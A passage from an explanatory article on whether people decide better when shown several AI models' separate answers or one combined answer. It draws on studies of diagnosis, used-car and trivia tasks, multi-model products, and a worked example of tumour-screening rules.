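The gains in a clinic would probably be smaller. Editors had chosen the cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound. The models are also old by now, and adding a physician improved the best model least, so physicians may have less to add to stronger models. The study scored the combined lists but did not test whether seeing a combined list would help a physician make a better final diagnosis.

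### A combined answer with or without its parts

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues comes closest to testing that last step, because only some participants saw the separate verdicts behind the AI's overall one. Without explanations, participants who saw only the overall verdict were right 61.8 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the separate verdicts were right 63.1 per cent of the time. With explanations, the figures were 63.9 and 66.9 per cent.

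Across both versions, showing the parts raised accuracy by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. When the two separate verdicts agreed, participants who could see them followed correct advice 80 per cent of the time, compared with 70.8 per cent for those who could not. But they rejected wrong advice less often, 25 per cent of the time compared with 37.5 per cent. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them changed these rates by less than a point.

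Always accepting the AI's overall verdict, which was right 75 per cent of the time, would have beaten all four groups. Participants overrode it in 30.5 per cent of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. But in this experiment a conflict did not make the verdict more likely to be wrong, so participants could not benefit from treating one as a warning. The separate verdicts also all came from one model, GPT-5.1, so the experiment can't show how people would use answers from different models.

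### When people combine answers well

The trivia tournaments run by Gor and colleagues had the opposite result. On the questions where teams could consult two AI teammates, the teams' own first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, and those of an AI teammate picked at random were right 59.4 per cent of the time. A perfect rule for choosing between the two AI answers would have been right 77.6 per cent of the time, but the teams' final answers were right 81.7 per cent of the time. In 5.5 per cent of cases, the teams reached a right answer that neither they nor the AI systems had given at first.

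These players had several advantages over the people judging used cars. They were experts, they could discuss the answers and check each suggestion against the clues in the question, and they saw how the same AI systems performed over many questions. When the two AI teammates disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1 per cent of the time early on and 75 per cent later. The comparison between first and final answers somewhat favours the final ones, because teams had more time to think before giving them.

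The patient can't check her advisers' answers in this way, so she is often better off with a rule. But a radiologist who can look again at the spot one system has marked is more like the trivia players.

### Products that consult several models

In March 2026, Microsoft announced two features for combining models, Model Council and Critique. Model Council shows the user reports from two models, with a summary by a third that points out differences in "magnitude, framing, or interpretation". Critique has one model draft a report and another review and improve it, so the user gets a single result. Critique is the default, while users have to select Model Council themselves and, according to Microsoft's support page, need to be in its early-access programme.

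The announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), gives test results for Critique but not for the feature that shows disagreement. On 100 research tasks graded by GPT-5.2, Critique scored 7 points higher than the best system in the benchmark's original paper. Its factual accuracy was 2.58 points higher than that of Microsoft's single-model version. These scores measure the quality of the reports, not what readers do with them.

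Other products also produce one answer but mark where the models differ. The AI search company Perplexity has its own Model Council, which at launch sent each question to models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 and had another model combine their answers, according to *Perplexity Launches "Model Council" to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released LLM Council, a free program in which the models review and rank each other's answers before a "Chairman" model writes the final one, as Language Log's *LLM Council* reports.

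None of these descriptions includes a measurement of whether users make better decisions. A company could test this fairly easily on questions with known answers, by giving some users the separate reports, some the combined answer and some a single model's answer, then comparing their final decisions.

### Reasons to show disagreement anyway

Accountability matters as well as accuracy. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert can be held accountable in a way that an algorithm can't, and that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-stakes uses. Their procedure partly meets this requirement, because at least one person has independently reached every answer it gives. But a doctor outvoted by a colleague and an AI system may still have to explain the diagnosis to the patient. The doctor and patient would both need to know about the disagreement, if only to decide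 whether another test is worthwhile.

A combined answer can also hide a warning. Foroudian's *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers* describes a product that combines answers from three companies' models and reduces errors by "only accepting information supported by consensus". If a dangerous drug interaction appeared in only one of the answers, a strict version of that rule would leave it out. Mishra and colleagues mention MEDLEY, a framework for medical AI that would keep minority views but is so far only a concept.

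A rule can also protect minority warnings without leaving the decision to the patient. Suppose three independent systems each detect 60 per cent of tumours and correctly clear 90 per cent of healthy scans. Of 10,000 people scanned, 100 have a tumour. The clinic could order a further test when a majority of the systems report a tumour, or when any one of them does:

| Rule for ordering a further test | Tumours found | Healthy people sent for a test |
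|---|---|---|
| At least two systems report a tumour | 65 | 277 |
| At least one system reports a tumour | 94 | 2,683 |

Acting on a single warning finds 29 more tumours but also leads to about 2,400 more unnecessary tests. With correlated errors, both differences would be smaller. Engelland's *Why consensus is not verification* describes a similar policy in software, where some code-review tools let a majority of AI agents approve routine changes but require unanimity for irreversible ones. Engelland calls agreement between AI advisers a "green light", which seems inconsistent with the article's warning that models share blind spots.

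Whether 29 tumours are worth 2,400 tests depends on how dangerous the tumours are, how unpleasant the test is and how people feel about the risk. More accurate advisers could improve the numbers in the table, but they couldn't settle that question. Similarly, a patient deciding whether to have surgery can reasonably let a rule estimate her chance of having a tumour, but a majority of AI systems in favour of surgery shouldn't decide how much risk she accepts.

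On matters of taste, combining answers can remove a useful suggestion. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) describes a small test in which 12 AI models gave their top three answers to questions such as what colour to paint a bedroom. Gemini suggested terracotta, while the others suggested green, cream and greige. A tally would drop terracotta, but someone who saw it on the list might like it best.
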